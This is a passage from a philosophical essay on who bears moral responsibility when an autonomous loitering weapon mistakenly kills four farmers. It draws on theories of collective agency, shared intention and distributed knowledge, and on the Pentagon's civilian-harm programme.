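Targeting boards bring such reasons together. For a planned air strike, staff propose a target, check the intelligence and the list of protected sites, and estimate civilian losses. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. With an autonomous weapon, the board can approve only a kind of target, an area and a period of time. It can't consider the particular convoy the weapon will find after forty minutes, so it has to anticipate whatever might matter about objects it hasn't seen. In the farmers' case, that meant connecting the snow, the tractors and the test result.

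One could therefore object that the mechanism that selected the farmers was the recognition software, which responds to shapes and not to moral reasons. Defenders of collective control would reply that the mechanism includes the procedures that determined where, when and in what weather the software would run. This reply works well for the decision to send the weapon out, but it gives the force control only over the risk when it comes to the choice of this convoy over another, which is about as much control as Himmelreich gives a commander.

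### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The best evidence on whether a large armed force reacts to moral reasons comes from a programme that covers all American military operations, whether or not they use autonomous weapons. Between 2013 and 2022, nine studies examined how the Department of Defense dealt with civilian harm. The department's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) took up 61 of their 68 recommendations, according to *Civilian Harm* (2024) by GAO, the congressional audit office. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, and Human Rights Watch (2022) called it the department's first attempt at a comprehensive policy on such harm. It placed specialists in the regional commands, where some argued against proposed strikes, and led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training, research and data.

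The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 officials had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. The work was slow even before the change of government. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified staff, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were primarily responsible for the actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out.

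In early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the programme's staff, keeping one small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the first option. The other two, who oversaw nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme. The actual cuts went much further than any commander had recommended. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* gives the figures for the whole programme and for Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) gives those for the Center.

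| | Staff before the cuts | Staff after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |

Central Command had said it needed at least nine people. The programme had cost about $80 million a year across the commands, a tiny part of the defence budget.

It is hard to say who made this decision. ProPublica's sources blame Hegseth, but the Inspector General found that by April 2026 he had not announced a decision on the proposals to change the programme. Officials had meanwhile stopped funding a database of civilian harm, stopped holding committee meetings, and reassigned staff. One official said their command had largely given up its civilian-harm work by March 2025, and another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

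Hegseth's side also had reasons. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant and that the department asked Congress for a repeal in May 2025. The Center has also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. In The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, a defence official claims that Palantir's Maven Smart System software gives civilians a "better layer of protection". An agent can respond to reasons and still reject its advisers' recommendations, so the cuts alone don't show that the Pentagon lacks guidance control.

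The Pentagon is probably reactive enough to reasons to meet Fischer and Ravizza's low standard. People in the department studied civilian deaths, and the department changed its conduct, though only after nine years. It may do so again. After American strikes killed hundreds of civilians in Yemen and Iran, including more than 100 children at a school in Minab, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed in April 2026 to restart the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders agreed. But ProPublica's *Empty Seat* notes that in September the United States sent no delegation to the international forum on civilian harm that it had founded with the Netherlands, although a spokesperson had said earlier that the department remained committed to its responsibilities.

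This standard was meant for blame, and an armed force can meet it while reacting far too slowly to prevent the next mistaken attack. People who want armed forces to control autonomous weapons presumably want something much more reliable. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which would help provide that reliability, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to auditors cited in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Of 64 planned efforts, 29 were incomplete in April, and the working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

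An armed force can still be to blame for killing civilians if it destroyed its own ability to notice them, even though it has become less receptive to reasons. We likewise blame drunk drivers for having got drunk while they could still think clearly. Central Command warned that the cuts would raise the risk of "target misidentification", so the Pentagon can't easily plead ignorance if they later contribute to a mistaken strike. It is unknown whether they contributed to the strike on the school. According to early reports on the investigation, the cause was outdated intelligence.

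### Guilt and moral understanding

Some critics say that an organization can't be a moral agent because it can't feel guilt or shame, as Devitt (2022) reports in a chapter on civilian harm. Defenders reply that guilt matters because it leads people to admit a wrong, make amends and try to change, and an organization can do all three. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, adds that groups can understand moral matters through their human members. His example is the British state's apology for giving patients contaminated blood. Many doctors, managers and politicians had each done something wrong, but he thinks only the state was fully to blame for harm on that scale.

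A more difficult version of the objection is that an armed force may not recognize moral reasons as moral, which guidance control requires. When Central Command defended its civilian-harm staff, it wrote that losing them would mean "decreased efficiency of U.S. lethal operations". McChrystal's reason for restricting air strikes was also partly strategic. An armed force that spares civilians only when doing so helps it win looks like a person who keeps promises only out of self-interest.

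The wording of the memos may not reveal much, because officers who cared about civilians had good reason to appeal to efficiency when they wrote to Hegseth. The 2022 plan described protecting civilians as a moral imperative as well as a condition of success. A better test is what a force does when morality and military advantage conflict, such as whether it calls off a useful attack because too many civilians would die. Armed forces sometimes do this, as the law requires. But the dispute over the Pentagon's programme can't settle the question, because the programme's defenders insisted that the two didn't conflict.

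The American political scientist Neta Crawford defends a more modest view in *Accountability for Killing* (2013). She describes militaries as imperfect moral agents, which can deliberate, act and learn but often do so badly. According to Devitt, Crawford distinguishes genuine accidents, deaths that commanders foresee and accept as military necessity, and what she calls systemic collateral damage, which comes from an organization's rules, procedures and training. She argues that militaries wrongly treat systemic deaths as accidents, or blame a few bad soldiers, although the institution shaped what those soldiers could see and do. The four farmers' deaths would probably count as systemic in her sense. Her view also fits the Pentagon's record, since an imperfect agent can learn something in 2022 and abandon it in 2025.

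### Only the members' control?

Individualists may accept all of this and still insist that a group's control is only its members' control, since people wrote the rules of engagement and every cut needed officials to carry it out. The philosopher Seumas Miller, for instance, rejects the idea that groups have minds.

List and Pettit reply with an example from physics. Suppose someone heats water in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. One particular molecule cracked the glass, but if it had missed, another would soon have done the same. To explain why the flask broke, we should mention the boiling water and not just the molecule. In the same way, an organization can be set up so that someone or other will almost certainly make a particular mistake. If equally competent people had been in the place of the Tester and the Commander, the farmers might well have died anyway.

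This is a good reason to explain some deaths by the organization, but a weaker reason to blame it, since nobody blames the water in the flask. An individualist will ask who put the flask on the stove. That question leads back to the people who maintained the procedure, unless there were so many of them that none was really in control.

Other critics think armies are too divided to be agents. In 2025 the Army's leadership wanted to abolish the civilian-harm programme, while the Joint Staff and the commanders defended it. Disagreement alone doesn't rule out agency, since a person can be torn too, but a procedure must settle the disagreement and the members must follow the decision. On civilian harm, the Pentagon's procedure had produced no announced decision after more than a year, and some officials acted on the decision they expected. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, said that in using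 AI the department struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". On some questions it may therefore be more accurate to treat a single command as the agent, and the Pentagon as several agents that share a budget.

### How far does the group extend?

Isaac Taylor, by contrast, proposes in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021) that the group agents within the military-industrial complex, and also the complex as a whole, be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. He accepts that individuals can sometimes be responsible, but not always. He thinks that holding these groups responsible may close the responsibility gap, or at least reduce its bad effects, and so make the use of such weapons permissible in more cases.

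The first half of the proposal is easier to accept. A manufacturer, a ministry and an air force each have a decision procedure. But the complex as a whole has no body whose decisions bind all of them, so it fails Collins's conditions. For this reason, the defenders of collective control described above hold that the whole chain of designers, investors, sellers and users is not an agent, although many of the organizations along it are. A procurement programme may be an exception if the ministry and the manufacturer run a joint safety board and both agree to follow its rulings. If the Designer and the Tester worked under such a board, it could be at fault for letting the weapon into service.

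Defenders also limit the group responsible for a strike to those within each organization who formed part of the mechanism behind it, by acting or by failing to act. This excludes a cook on the same base but includes a board member who votes against a weapon and stays on the board. She can leave the group by resigning and opposing the decision from outside.

Blaming only the group of people behind one strike is fairer to the cook than blaming the whole army, but that group may stop existing as soon as its members change jobs, and then it can't learn from the strike. French's organization keeps its identity when its staff change. If we want an agent that can reform its testing system, we have to blame the lasting organization and its procedures, regardless of who held the posts that day.

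### Can the weapon be a member?

The same defenders say that an autonomous weapon can belong to the group. They imagine a committee that includes a psychopath, someone who can follow arguments and predict consequences but isn't moved by moral reasons. The committee as a whole can still respond to moral reasons, and the psychopath can contribute useful judgments. A weapon could take part in the same way. It would share in the group's responsibility as a member, even though it could not deserve blame as an individual.

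To be a member, the weapon must also be committed to the group's procedure. Defenders define this commitment by behaviour: people in the force expect the weapon to carry out the group's decisions, and if it doesn't, they demand an explanation and remove or reprogram it. But soldiers treat a jamming rifle in much the same way, and nobody considers the rifle a member of the army. Erskine regards present AI systems as tools because they cannot reflect on their own reasons. This seems the better description of a weapon that compares camera images with stored examples of missile launchers.

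Storrs-Fox accepts that groups can have AI members, but he argues that a mixed group is to blame for an action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action. For this, humans must play an appropriate role in producing the action, and merely launching the weapon might not be enough. He also denies that we can always blame the human members as a separate group. The left-handed employees of a company don't form an agent, and they still wouldn't if AI systems replaced all their right-handed colleagues. So if an armed force handed most of its targeting work to machines, there might be no group, mixed or human, that was fit to be blamed.

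List drew a more general parallel between organizations and AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Both can be nonhuman agents that pursue goals, and both can cause harm for which it is hard to blame any particular person. He tentatively concludes that AI systems could in principle become responsible moral agents, as he thinks some organizations already are. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if someone else has taken on liability for what they do. An armed force could take on that liability in advance, whether or not its weapons count as members of the force.

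## Who intends a killing by an autonomous weapon?

In the farmers' case, the Commander intended to destroy missile launchers. Nobody intended to kill the four farmers or had any intention about their convoy, because the weapon found it when nobody could call off the attack. This differs from most military mistakes, in which a soldier who shoots a man he wrongly takes for a combatant, for example, at least intends to shoot that man.

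We usually blame people more for harm they intend than for harm they cause by mistake. Most philosophers also explain joint action in terms of intention, so anyone who thinks that several of the six are jointly responsible has to say what, if anything, they intended together.

### Aiming at a description

A military order can specify a particular target or any target of a certain kind, just as someone may want the taxi with her suitcase in it or any taxi that comes. Miller (2025) distinguishes choosing a target before a mission from choosing one during it. American officials chose Osama bin Laden as a target before the raid that killed him, but someone still had to recognize him during the raid. People can also choose a whole class of targets before a mission, such as all enemy combatants in an area, and leave a weapon to find them. The Commander did this with the launchers in the box.

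Someone can intend a killing without picking the victim. A poisoner who puts arsenic in a village well intends to kill whoever drinks from it, and it's no defence that he had no particular villager in mind. Likewise, an intention to attack whatever fits a description covers everything that fits, including things nobody has seen. If the weapon had found a real launcher that nobody knew about, the Commander would have destroyed it intentionally. The Commander's intention doesn't cover the tractors, because they weren't launchers.

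However, the Commander and the software used different descriptions of the target. The Commander had missile launchers in mind, while the software searched for patterns in camera images. Tractors in snow fitted the software's description but not the Commander's. Miller argues that programmers can only give a weapon physical stand-ins for morally important categories. One of his examples is a rule to shoot only at armed bipeds in light blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by.

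In a sense, the Commander intended to attack whatever the software picked, since that was the means of destroying launchers. But suppose a woman dials the number listed for her doctor and reaches a stranger because the list is wrong. She dialled that number intentionally, but she didn't intend to ring a stranger. We can still ask whether she should have trusted the list, and whether the Commander should have trusted the software.

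People can also foresee harm without intending it. The usual test of intent is whether the plan would have failed if the harm hadn't happened. An officer who bombs an arms factory may know that the night watchman will die, but the plan would work just as well if the watchman were at home. If the operators in Zaporizhzhia wanted only to burn propane tanks, they probably foresaw deaths without aiming at them. If they wanted to terrorize the city, the deaths were part of the aim. The Commander in the farmers' case neither intended nor foresaw the farmers' deaths.

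Someone can also foresee mistakes without knowing where they will happen. Suppose an armed force knows that one in two hundred attacks by its loitering weapons hits civilians by mistake. If it carries out a thousand attacks, it should expect about five such mistakes. Whoever approved the whole campaign therefore foresaw several, even though each commander may reasonably expect none on a given day.

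### Interlocking plans and joint commitments

A shared intention consists of the linked attitudes by which several people intend to do something together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses the philosopher John Searle's example of people running to a shelter, either separately or as part of something they are doing together. Their movements can be identical in both cases, so Searle looks for the difference in what they intend.

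The American philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of ordinary individual ones. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, says that two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if they meet five conditions:

1. Each intends that they travel together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Throwing the other person into the boot of the car doesn't count.
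3. Each intends that they do it through subplans that mesh, and that they respond to each other on the way.
4. Each will keep the intention if, but only if, the other does, other things being equal.
5. These facts are largely out in the open between them.

He claims that these conditions are enough for a shared intention, but allows that there may be other ways to have one. The two travellers can have different reasons for going, but their more detailed plans must be compatible. *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro 2011) illustrates this with two people who both want to cook dinner together. One wants to deglaze the pan with water, and the other secretly replaces the water with wine, so their subplans don't mesh.

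The Commander and the Operator come close to meeting these conditions with respect to destroying the launchers in the box. The fourth is doubtful, since the Commander might have found another operator if this one had refused. Rank is also a problem, because Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, limits his theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, which excludes even an orchestra with a conductor.

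Shapiro, a legal philosopher at Yale, thinks authority is easy to add to an account of shared intention. He imagines friends sailing from New York to Nova Scotia who appoint a captain because they couldn't coordinate in storms on their last trip. If two of them disagree about where to stop, the captain can make their subplans mesh by giving an order, since the crew intend to adopt the captain's orders as part of their own plans. With authority added, the Commander and the Operator probably share an intention. So does the Analyst, if the Analyst knew about the mission and meant to help it succeed.

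The Designer, the Tester and the Procurer don't share that intention. The mission didn't exist when they did their work, and on Bratman's theory, someone who intends that "we" do something must have some idea of who "we" are. They may have shared an earlier intention to bring a reliable weapon into service. But if the Tester was counting on a retest and the Procurer waived it without telling the Tester, their subplans no longer meshed, like those of the two cooks.

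Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, denies that shared intentions are made of individual ones. She imagines two people who agree to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each decides to go only halfway but hasn't yet told the other. Gilbert thinks they still share the intention to reach the top, because they have a joint commitment. People form a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together to act, as far as possible, like a single body with that intention. Nobody can cancel the commitment alone. If one hiker stops, the other has the standing to complain, because they owe it to each other to carry on.

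On this theory, the Operator could secretly lose faith in the mission and still be part of the shared intention. Gilbert thinks that even people who agree under threat can be jointly committed, so a reluctant conscript could be too. The Analyst is part of the shared intention if they joined in planning the mission. The Commander could then rebuke the Analyst for not mentioning the tractors, at least if their joint undertaking included reporting such things. But the Designer never expressed any readiness to the Commander, and neither did the Procurer, unless approving the weapon for general use counts as an open offer to whoever might use it.

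The obligations Gilbert describes hold only between the parties. She accepts that two people who plan something evil owe it to each other to do their parts, although morally they ought not to. So even if the Analyst owed the Commander a fuller report, this doesn't yet explain what anyone owed the farmers. Bratman doubts that sharing an intention creates obligations at all. He imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist that they owe each other nothing, and he thinks they could still play together.

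### Participants who don't care about the goal

Many people contribute to a war without caring about any particular mission, or even about winning. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz requires only a participatory intention, which is an intention to contribute to what the group is doing. Contributors needn't intend the whole undertaking to succeed.

In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) describes a bank robbery in which a guard is killed. The driver knew he was taking part in a robbery, but not that the target was a bank. A gun dealer sold the robbers a shotgun after failing to check the buyer's police record. Kutz asks whether the "they" in "they robbed the bank" includes either man.

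The Designer resembles the driver, having known that the software would help an armed force destroy launchers, but not when or where. If an intention to contribute is enough to count as participation, the Designer participated in the force's general effort to destroy enemy launchers. Like the gun dealer, the Procurer skipped a check. However, the dealer may not have wanted to contribute to a robbery, while the Procurer acquired the weapon so that the force could use it. The Procurer therefore both took part and was careless.

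Shapiro thinks even Kutz requires too much commitment. In his example, Abel hires Baker to scrape the old paint off a house and Charlie to put on the new coat. Neither cares whether the house gets painted. If Charlie threatened to quit halfway, Baker would do nothing about it, because Abel will pay him anyway. Yet if they both finish their work, they have intentionally painted the house together. Shapiro says that a group does something together intentionally when:

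1. There is a shared plan for the group to do it.
2. Each member intentionally follows their part of the plan.
3. Members resolve conflicts about it peacefully and openly.
4. The first three facts are common knowledge.
5. The activity takes place because of the plan and because members follow it.

A group shares a plan only if someone designed it at least partly so that the members could carry out the activity together, and each member accepts it. Accepting the plan means committing to do one's own part and to let the others do theirs. Members don't have to know the whole plan, but they must be able to find out the parts that concern them and the people they are likely to deal with.

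This fits armies well, since soldiers and suppliers often work for pay or because they have to. The Designer could be working only for the salary and still share in a plan to build the weapon. But the Commander drew up the plan for the box long after the Designer had finished, and nobody asked the Designer to accept it. Military secrecy may also have kept the Designer from learning about it.

| Theory | What makes someone a participant | Commander, Operator and Analyst | Designer, Tester and Procurer |
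|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman, with authority added | Intending that "we" do it, through each other's plans | Inside, if the Analyst knew of the mission | Outside |
| Gilbert | Openly expressing readiness to be committed together | Inside, if the Analyst joined in the planning | Outside |
| Kutz | Intending to contribute | Inside | Inside the general effort to destroy launchers |
| Shapiro | Accepting a shared plan and following one's part | Inside, if the Analyst had a part in the plan | Inside the plan to supply the weapon, outside the plan for this box |

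Whether the Designer and the Procurer took part therefore depends largely on how broadly we describe the activity. They took no part in the search of this box on this day, but they did take part in the force's whole effort against enemy launchers. So, perhaps, did a payroll clerk who wanted to help the war effort. As the description gets broader, we can infer less from a person's participation about their responsibility for these four deaths.

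Even the people who clearly shared an intention meant to destroy launchers, and the weapon didn't destroy any. They intentionally searched the box together, but killing the farmers was not a joint intentional act.

### Miller's account of joint responsibility

Miller bases joint responsibility on joint action. On his account, several people perform a joint action if each intentionally does something, correctly believing that their actions will together achieve an end that each of them has. This end, which he calls a collective end, must be interdependent, meaning that none of them would have it if the others didn't, and they must all know this.

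He illustrates the account with a drone strike. A soldier on the ground reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. A drone flies over and sends back close-up video, and members of its crew correctly judge from it that the man is a terrorist laying a bomb. Their commander then orders the drone's operator to fire, and the man dies.

Miller simplifies this to an analyst, who identifies the man, and an operator, who fires. The analyst's act is epistemic, because it aims at knowledge, while the operator's is kinetic, because it applies physical force. The two acts depend on each other, because the operator won't fire without the identification and the analyst wouldn't pass it on without expecting the operator to fire. Their collective end is to kill the man if and only if they know he is laying a bomb.

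Each person is responsible for their own act and, only jointly with the others, for the man's death. The analyst therefore can't avoid responsibility by saying that only the operator killed him, and the operator can't avoid it by saying that identifying him was someone else's job. Miller distinguishes this moral responsibility from institutional responsibility, which people have because of their posts. The armed force's rules might make the commander alone institutionally responsible for the strike, even though everyone involved is jointly morally responsible for it.

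Miller then asks whether robots could replace the analyst and the operator. He thinks they could imitate a joint action but not perform one, for several reasons:

- A machine has only the aims that someone programmed into it. It can't care about an end for its own sake or recognize a moral reason as moral.
- The dependence would run in one direction. The robot operator would need the identification, but the robot analyst would identify the man whether or not anyone was going to shoot.
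- If a weapon needs two robots to pull the trigger, and each is to pull only if the other does, they could wait for each other forever unless one controlled the other. People can get out of such a deadlock by negotiating as equals.

The deadlock argument is weak. Engineers could program both machines to fire at an agreed time after each has confirmed that it is ready, without putting either in charge. The argument from one-way dependence is also a problem for Miller's own account, because many human analysts write reports without knowing who will act on them. If the Analyst in the farmers' case filed a routine description of the area, the Analyst didn't share a collective end with the Commander either. Miller's better reason is that a machine can't see why an end matters and adopt it for that reason. This doesn't depend on how programmers connect the machines.

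In the drone case, people decide whether the man is laying a bomb, and then a person fires, but the loitering weapon both identified its target and fired. The only joint action left to people was deciding to send it after launchers in that box. Miller allows for joint responsibility for such decisions, and holds commanders responsible both for jointly choosing a class of targets and for jointly deciding to use a machine against it.

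Miller wouldn't approve of this loitering weapon, though, because it flew with a human out of the loop for its last thirty minutes, and he thinks such weapons should be prohibited. He accepts some weapons with a human on the loop. *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (Miller, 2025), a shorter policy note, describes a warship under attack from a large squadron of manned aircraft, with no civilians nearby. The crew can't judge each aircraft separately, but they can stop the weapon system at any time. The commanders who decided to use it share responsibility for the outcome, good or bad, even if it mistakes an ally's aircraft for the enemy's.

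Miller also says that commanders are responsible for unjust harm if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon's results were unpredictable and used it anyway. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. The Tester, who knew about the fault, could be among them, and so could the Procurer if the Procurer had read the test record. But they would be responsible because of what they knew, even if they had no collective end with the Commander.

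### Redesigning the roles

If existing roles leave a gap, Miller proposes to change them. Armed forces create duties by creating posts, and once someone holds a post, we can hold that person responsible for failing to perform its duties. In the warship case, the commanders could plan for such attacks and make it their joint duty to use the system against them. They would then have a moral responsibility that they didn't have before.

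The same method could have helped the farmers. The force could have made the Tester and the Commander's staff jointly responsible for ensuring that nobody launched the weapon without knowing its recorded faults. The Tester's job would then have ended only when the warning reached the people planning missions, and it would no longer be an excuse that the fault "was found and written down". The force could also have required the Analyst to check the list of known faults against what was in the area. If people had then ignored either duty, it would be much easier to say who had failed.

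This proposal is practical, but it applies only to future attacks, because nobody can be fairly blamed under a duty that didn't exist at the time. A duty is also of little use unless its holder can perform it. A Tester who isn't allowed to know which units have the weapon, for example, can't warn them. People who share a duty may also each assume that the other has done the work. An armed force would probably need to specify who does what, as well as who shares responsibility for the result.

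### Can a lawful plan carry blame for an unlawful result?

Criminal law sometimes holds people responsible for killings they neither committed nor intended, because they joined a plan. Kutz (2004), in *The Difference Uniforms Make*, gives an example loosely based on a California case. A man agrees to drive the getaway car for two friends who are robbing a liquor store. One of them waves a gun, and the owner's wife shoots him dead. The driver, who never left the car, is convicted of murdering his accomplice. Each member of a criminal group is responsible for the others' foreseeable acts in carrying out their plan, and the court treats the death as a result of the robbers' recklessness. International courts have used a related doctrine called joint criminal enterprise.

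In war, taking part in collective violence often protects a person from punishment. Kutz also imagines a sergeant in an invading army who shoots the guards at a refinery. Although the invasion is illegal, the sergeant can't be punished for murder, because he killed as a member of a regular army and obeyed the rules on how to fight. Yet taking part in collective violence makes the driver guilty of a killing he didn't commit. Sharing a plan can't explain both results by itself, so the content of the plan and the rules that govern it must matter too.

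The farmers' case also differs from the robbery because destroying enemy launchers in a war can be lawful. Unlike the Operator, the driver had already done something wrong by joining the robbery.

Two variations on the case separate intention from fault. Suppose first that everyone shares the same intention to destroy launchers, but the force has tested the weapon thoroughly in snow, and the same four people die because of a defect that no reasonable test would have found. This looks like a terrible accident, and the shared intention gives us little reason to blame anyone. Now suppose that one officer designs, buys and launches the weapon alone, knowing that it mistakes tractors for launchers in snow and that both are in the box. The officer shares no intention with anyone but is plainly to blame. A shared intention is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for blame, which depends on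 fault in taking the risk.

Lawyers and philosophers usually divide such fault into recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed. The Procurer was probably reckless if they read the Tester's record and waived the retest to save time, and was negligent if they didn't read it. The Designer was negligent if the force had asked for a weapon that worked in winter. The Commander was negligent if a reasonable commander would have asked how snow affects the weapon. It is hard to find any fault in the Operator, who had no reason to abort.

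Defenders of joint responsibility can reply that sharing a plan affects how much care each person owes. Bratman points out that if I intend that we travel together and know you need help with your luggage, it would be irrational not to help, because what I intend includes your part. Similarly, an analyst who intends that the force destroy only launchers has a reason to think about what the weapon might hit by mistake. Someone who merely files reports has less reason to. So a shared intention may make it negligent to ignore a problem in a colleague's part of the work, even though it doesn't make anyone guilty of a killing that nobody in the group intended.

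The reply helps only if the person could have noticed the problem. A negligence charge against the Analyst or the Commander requires showing which question a reasonable person would have asked, and whether anyone they could reach had the answer.

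## Can an organization know what its weapon will do when no member does?

The Commander never asked what snow does to the weapon, although the armed force had the answer on file. The Tester knew about the fault, the Analyst knew about the tractors and the Commander knew about the snow. If this means the force as a whole knew its weapon would attack tractors, it took that risk knowingly, which is usually worse than failing to notice it.

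Control depends on knowledge too. A driver can't steer around a hole she doesn't know about, and a mechanism that responds to moral reasons can respond only to the ones that reach it. When people are at fault for not knowing something, the fault usually lies in an earlier failure to find out.

### Someone, everyone and nobody

Logicians write Kᵢφ for "person i knows that φ is true". In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) extend this notation to groups. They studied networks of computers, where each machine can act only on its own information, but their definitions work just as well for offices. They assume that nobody can know something false, and that what people know depends only on their initial information and what they have observed since.

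- Distributed knowledge, Dφ: anyone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ.
- Someone knows, Sφ: at least one member knows φ.
- Everyone knows, Eφ: every member knows φ.
- Common knowledge, Cφ: everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Each of these implies the ones above it, so common knowledge is the strongest and distributed knowledge the weakest.

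A group has distributed knowledge of φ if φ is true in every situation that no member can rule out. In the farmers' case, it may or may not be snowing, there may or may not be tractors in the box, and the weapon may or may not attack tractors in snow. That makes eight possible situations, and the tractors are in danger only in the one where all three are true.

| Whose information | Situations still possible | Situations in which tractors are in danger |
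|---|---|---|
| Tester, Analyst or Commander alone | 4 | 1 |
| Any two of them together | 2 | 1 |
| All three together | 1 | 1 |

So the three had distributed knowledge of the danger, though none of them individually knew of it. Two of them together wouldn't have known of it either, but they would have known what to ask. If the Tester had spoken to the Commander, one of them would probably have wondered whether there were any tractors nearby.

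Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for turning distributed knowledge into something that at least one member knows. Their example is a network that has stalled because its machines are all waiting for each other. No single machine can detect this until a program collects their reports. Sharing can also go one way. *Learning What Others Know* (2021) describes how one agent becomes "epistemically superior" to another by learning everything the other knows. The Commander could have saved the farmers by reading the other two people's files, even if they had learned nothing in return.

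Sometimes a group needs more than one informed member. In a well-known puzzle, two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have known that he was the muddy one and said yes, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons in the same way, and both say yes the second time. This wouldn't have worked if the father had told each child privately, because Alice would not have known that Bob knew at least one of them was muddy.

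An armed force that warns people about a fault faces a similar problem. Suppose the force had emailed the Analyst and the Commander separately about the snow fault. If the Commander then heard nothing about tractors, there might have been none, or the Analyst might never have received the email. If the force had briefed them together and told the Analyst to report any tractors, the Analyst's silence would have been fairly good evidence that the box was clear.

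### Separate files

Distributed knowledge among an organization's members isn't enough for the organization itself to know something, because people can have distributed knowledge without belonging to any organization. The Tester and one of the farmers also had distributed knowledge of the danger, since the farmer knew about both the tractors and the snow. But they had never met, and nobody would say that the two formed a group that knew the weapon would attack.

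The definition also assumes a perfect reasoner who draws every conclusion from the pooled facts, which real people don't do. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, asks whether someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has at least five dollars. Most people have the information they need but don't know that the answer is no until they add the amounts. Similarly, an officer with all three reports in her inbox might not connect them.

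A group can have distributed knowledge that its members could not all learn by communicating. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) describes distributed knowledge as what would emerge if the members were allowed to communicate, but *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) calls this a misconception. For example, what the members separately know may together imply that "the tractors are in danger and the Commander doesn't know it", but that statement becomes false as soon as someone tells the Commander. Distributed knowledge therefore depends on what the members' information implies, whether or not anyone has a way of putting that information together.

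### Finding a ship's position

A navigation team does have a way to combine what its members observe. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins began the research for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) on the bridge of a US Navy ship. The book describes how a team of about five finds a ship's position near land every few minutes. Crew members on either side of the ship sight landmarks and read off their directions. Another writes down the readings, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. Two lines cross at the ship's position, and a third serves as a check.

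The crew member looking at a lighthouse knows its direction but not the ship's position, and the plotter may never see the lighthouse. The chart also draws on the work of surveyors who may have died long ago. Hutchins concluded that the team and its instruments carry out a computation that no member carries out alone, and that the team has cognitive properties its members lack.

The plotter can read the ship's position off the chart, so this isn't quite a case of a group knowing something that no member knows. But the navigators have a routine that was missing in the farmers' case. It brings the pieces together at fixed times and gives the result to the officer steering the ship. The navigators can also catch each other's mistakes. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier article by Hutchins, mentions that overlapping knowledge in the team is important. A plotter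 who used to take bearings can tell when a reading looks wrong. The Commander and the Tester presumably had no such experience of each other's work.

Later researchers applied similar ideas to situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on around you and what is likely to happen next. Neville Stanton and colleagues argued in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006) that this awareness is spread over the people and devices in a system. They think people can have different pictures of the situation, as long as the pictures are compatible and everyone gets what they need for their own tasks. Critics such as Mica Endsley reply that only people are aware of anything, and that a display merely contains data. The practical advice holds even if the critics are right. The Commander needed only the line about tractors, not the whole test report. People can die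 for lack of such information even when no autonomous weapon is involved, as in 1994, when American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq.

### What does it take for a group to believe something?

Philosophers usually think that knowing something involves believing it, so whether the force knew about the danger depends partly on what it takes for a group to believe something. Gilbert explains group belief, like shared intention, through joint commitment. On her account, a committee believes that a weapon is safe if its members have jointly committed to accept this as a body, whatever they think in private.

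The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that if a group believes whatever its members jointly accept, lying becomes too difficult for it. As Dunn explains in a review of her 2021 book, *The Epistemology of Groups*, a liar must assert something while believing it to be false. If the board of the tobacco company Philip Morris jointly accepted that cigarettes were safe, the company would believe it, and so could not be lying when it told the public so. In the same way, a defence ministry could make false claims about a weapon without lying if its leaders had jointly accepted them.

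List and Pettit hold that a group's beliefs depend on its procedure for combining its members' beliefs. In Pettit's dilemma, for example, the strike board concludes that it should launch although no officer thinks so. Lackey thinks her objection works here too, because a group could keep changing its procedure until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn replies that a group can't choose what to believe if its charter fixes the procedure and its members report their honest beliefs. This seems right, at least for groups that can't easily amend their charters.

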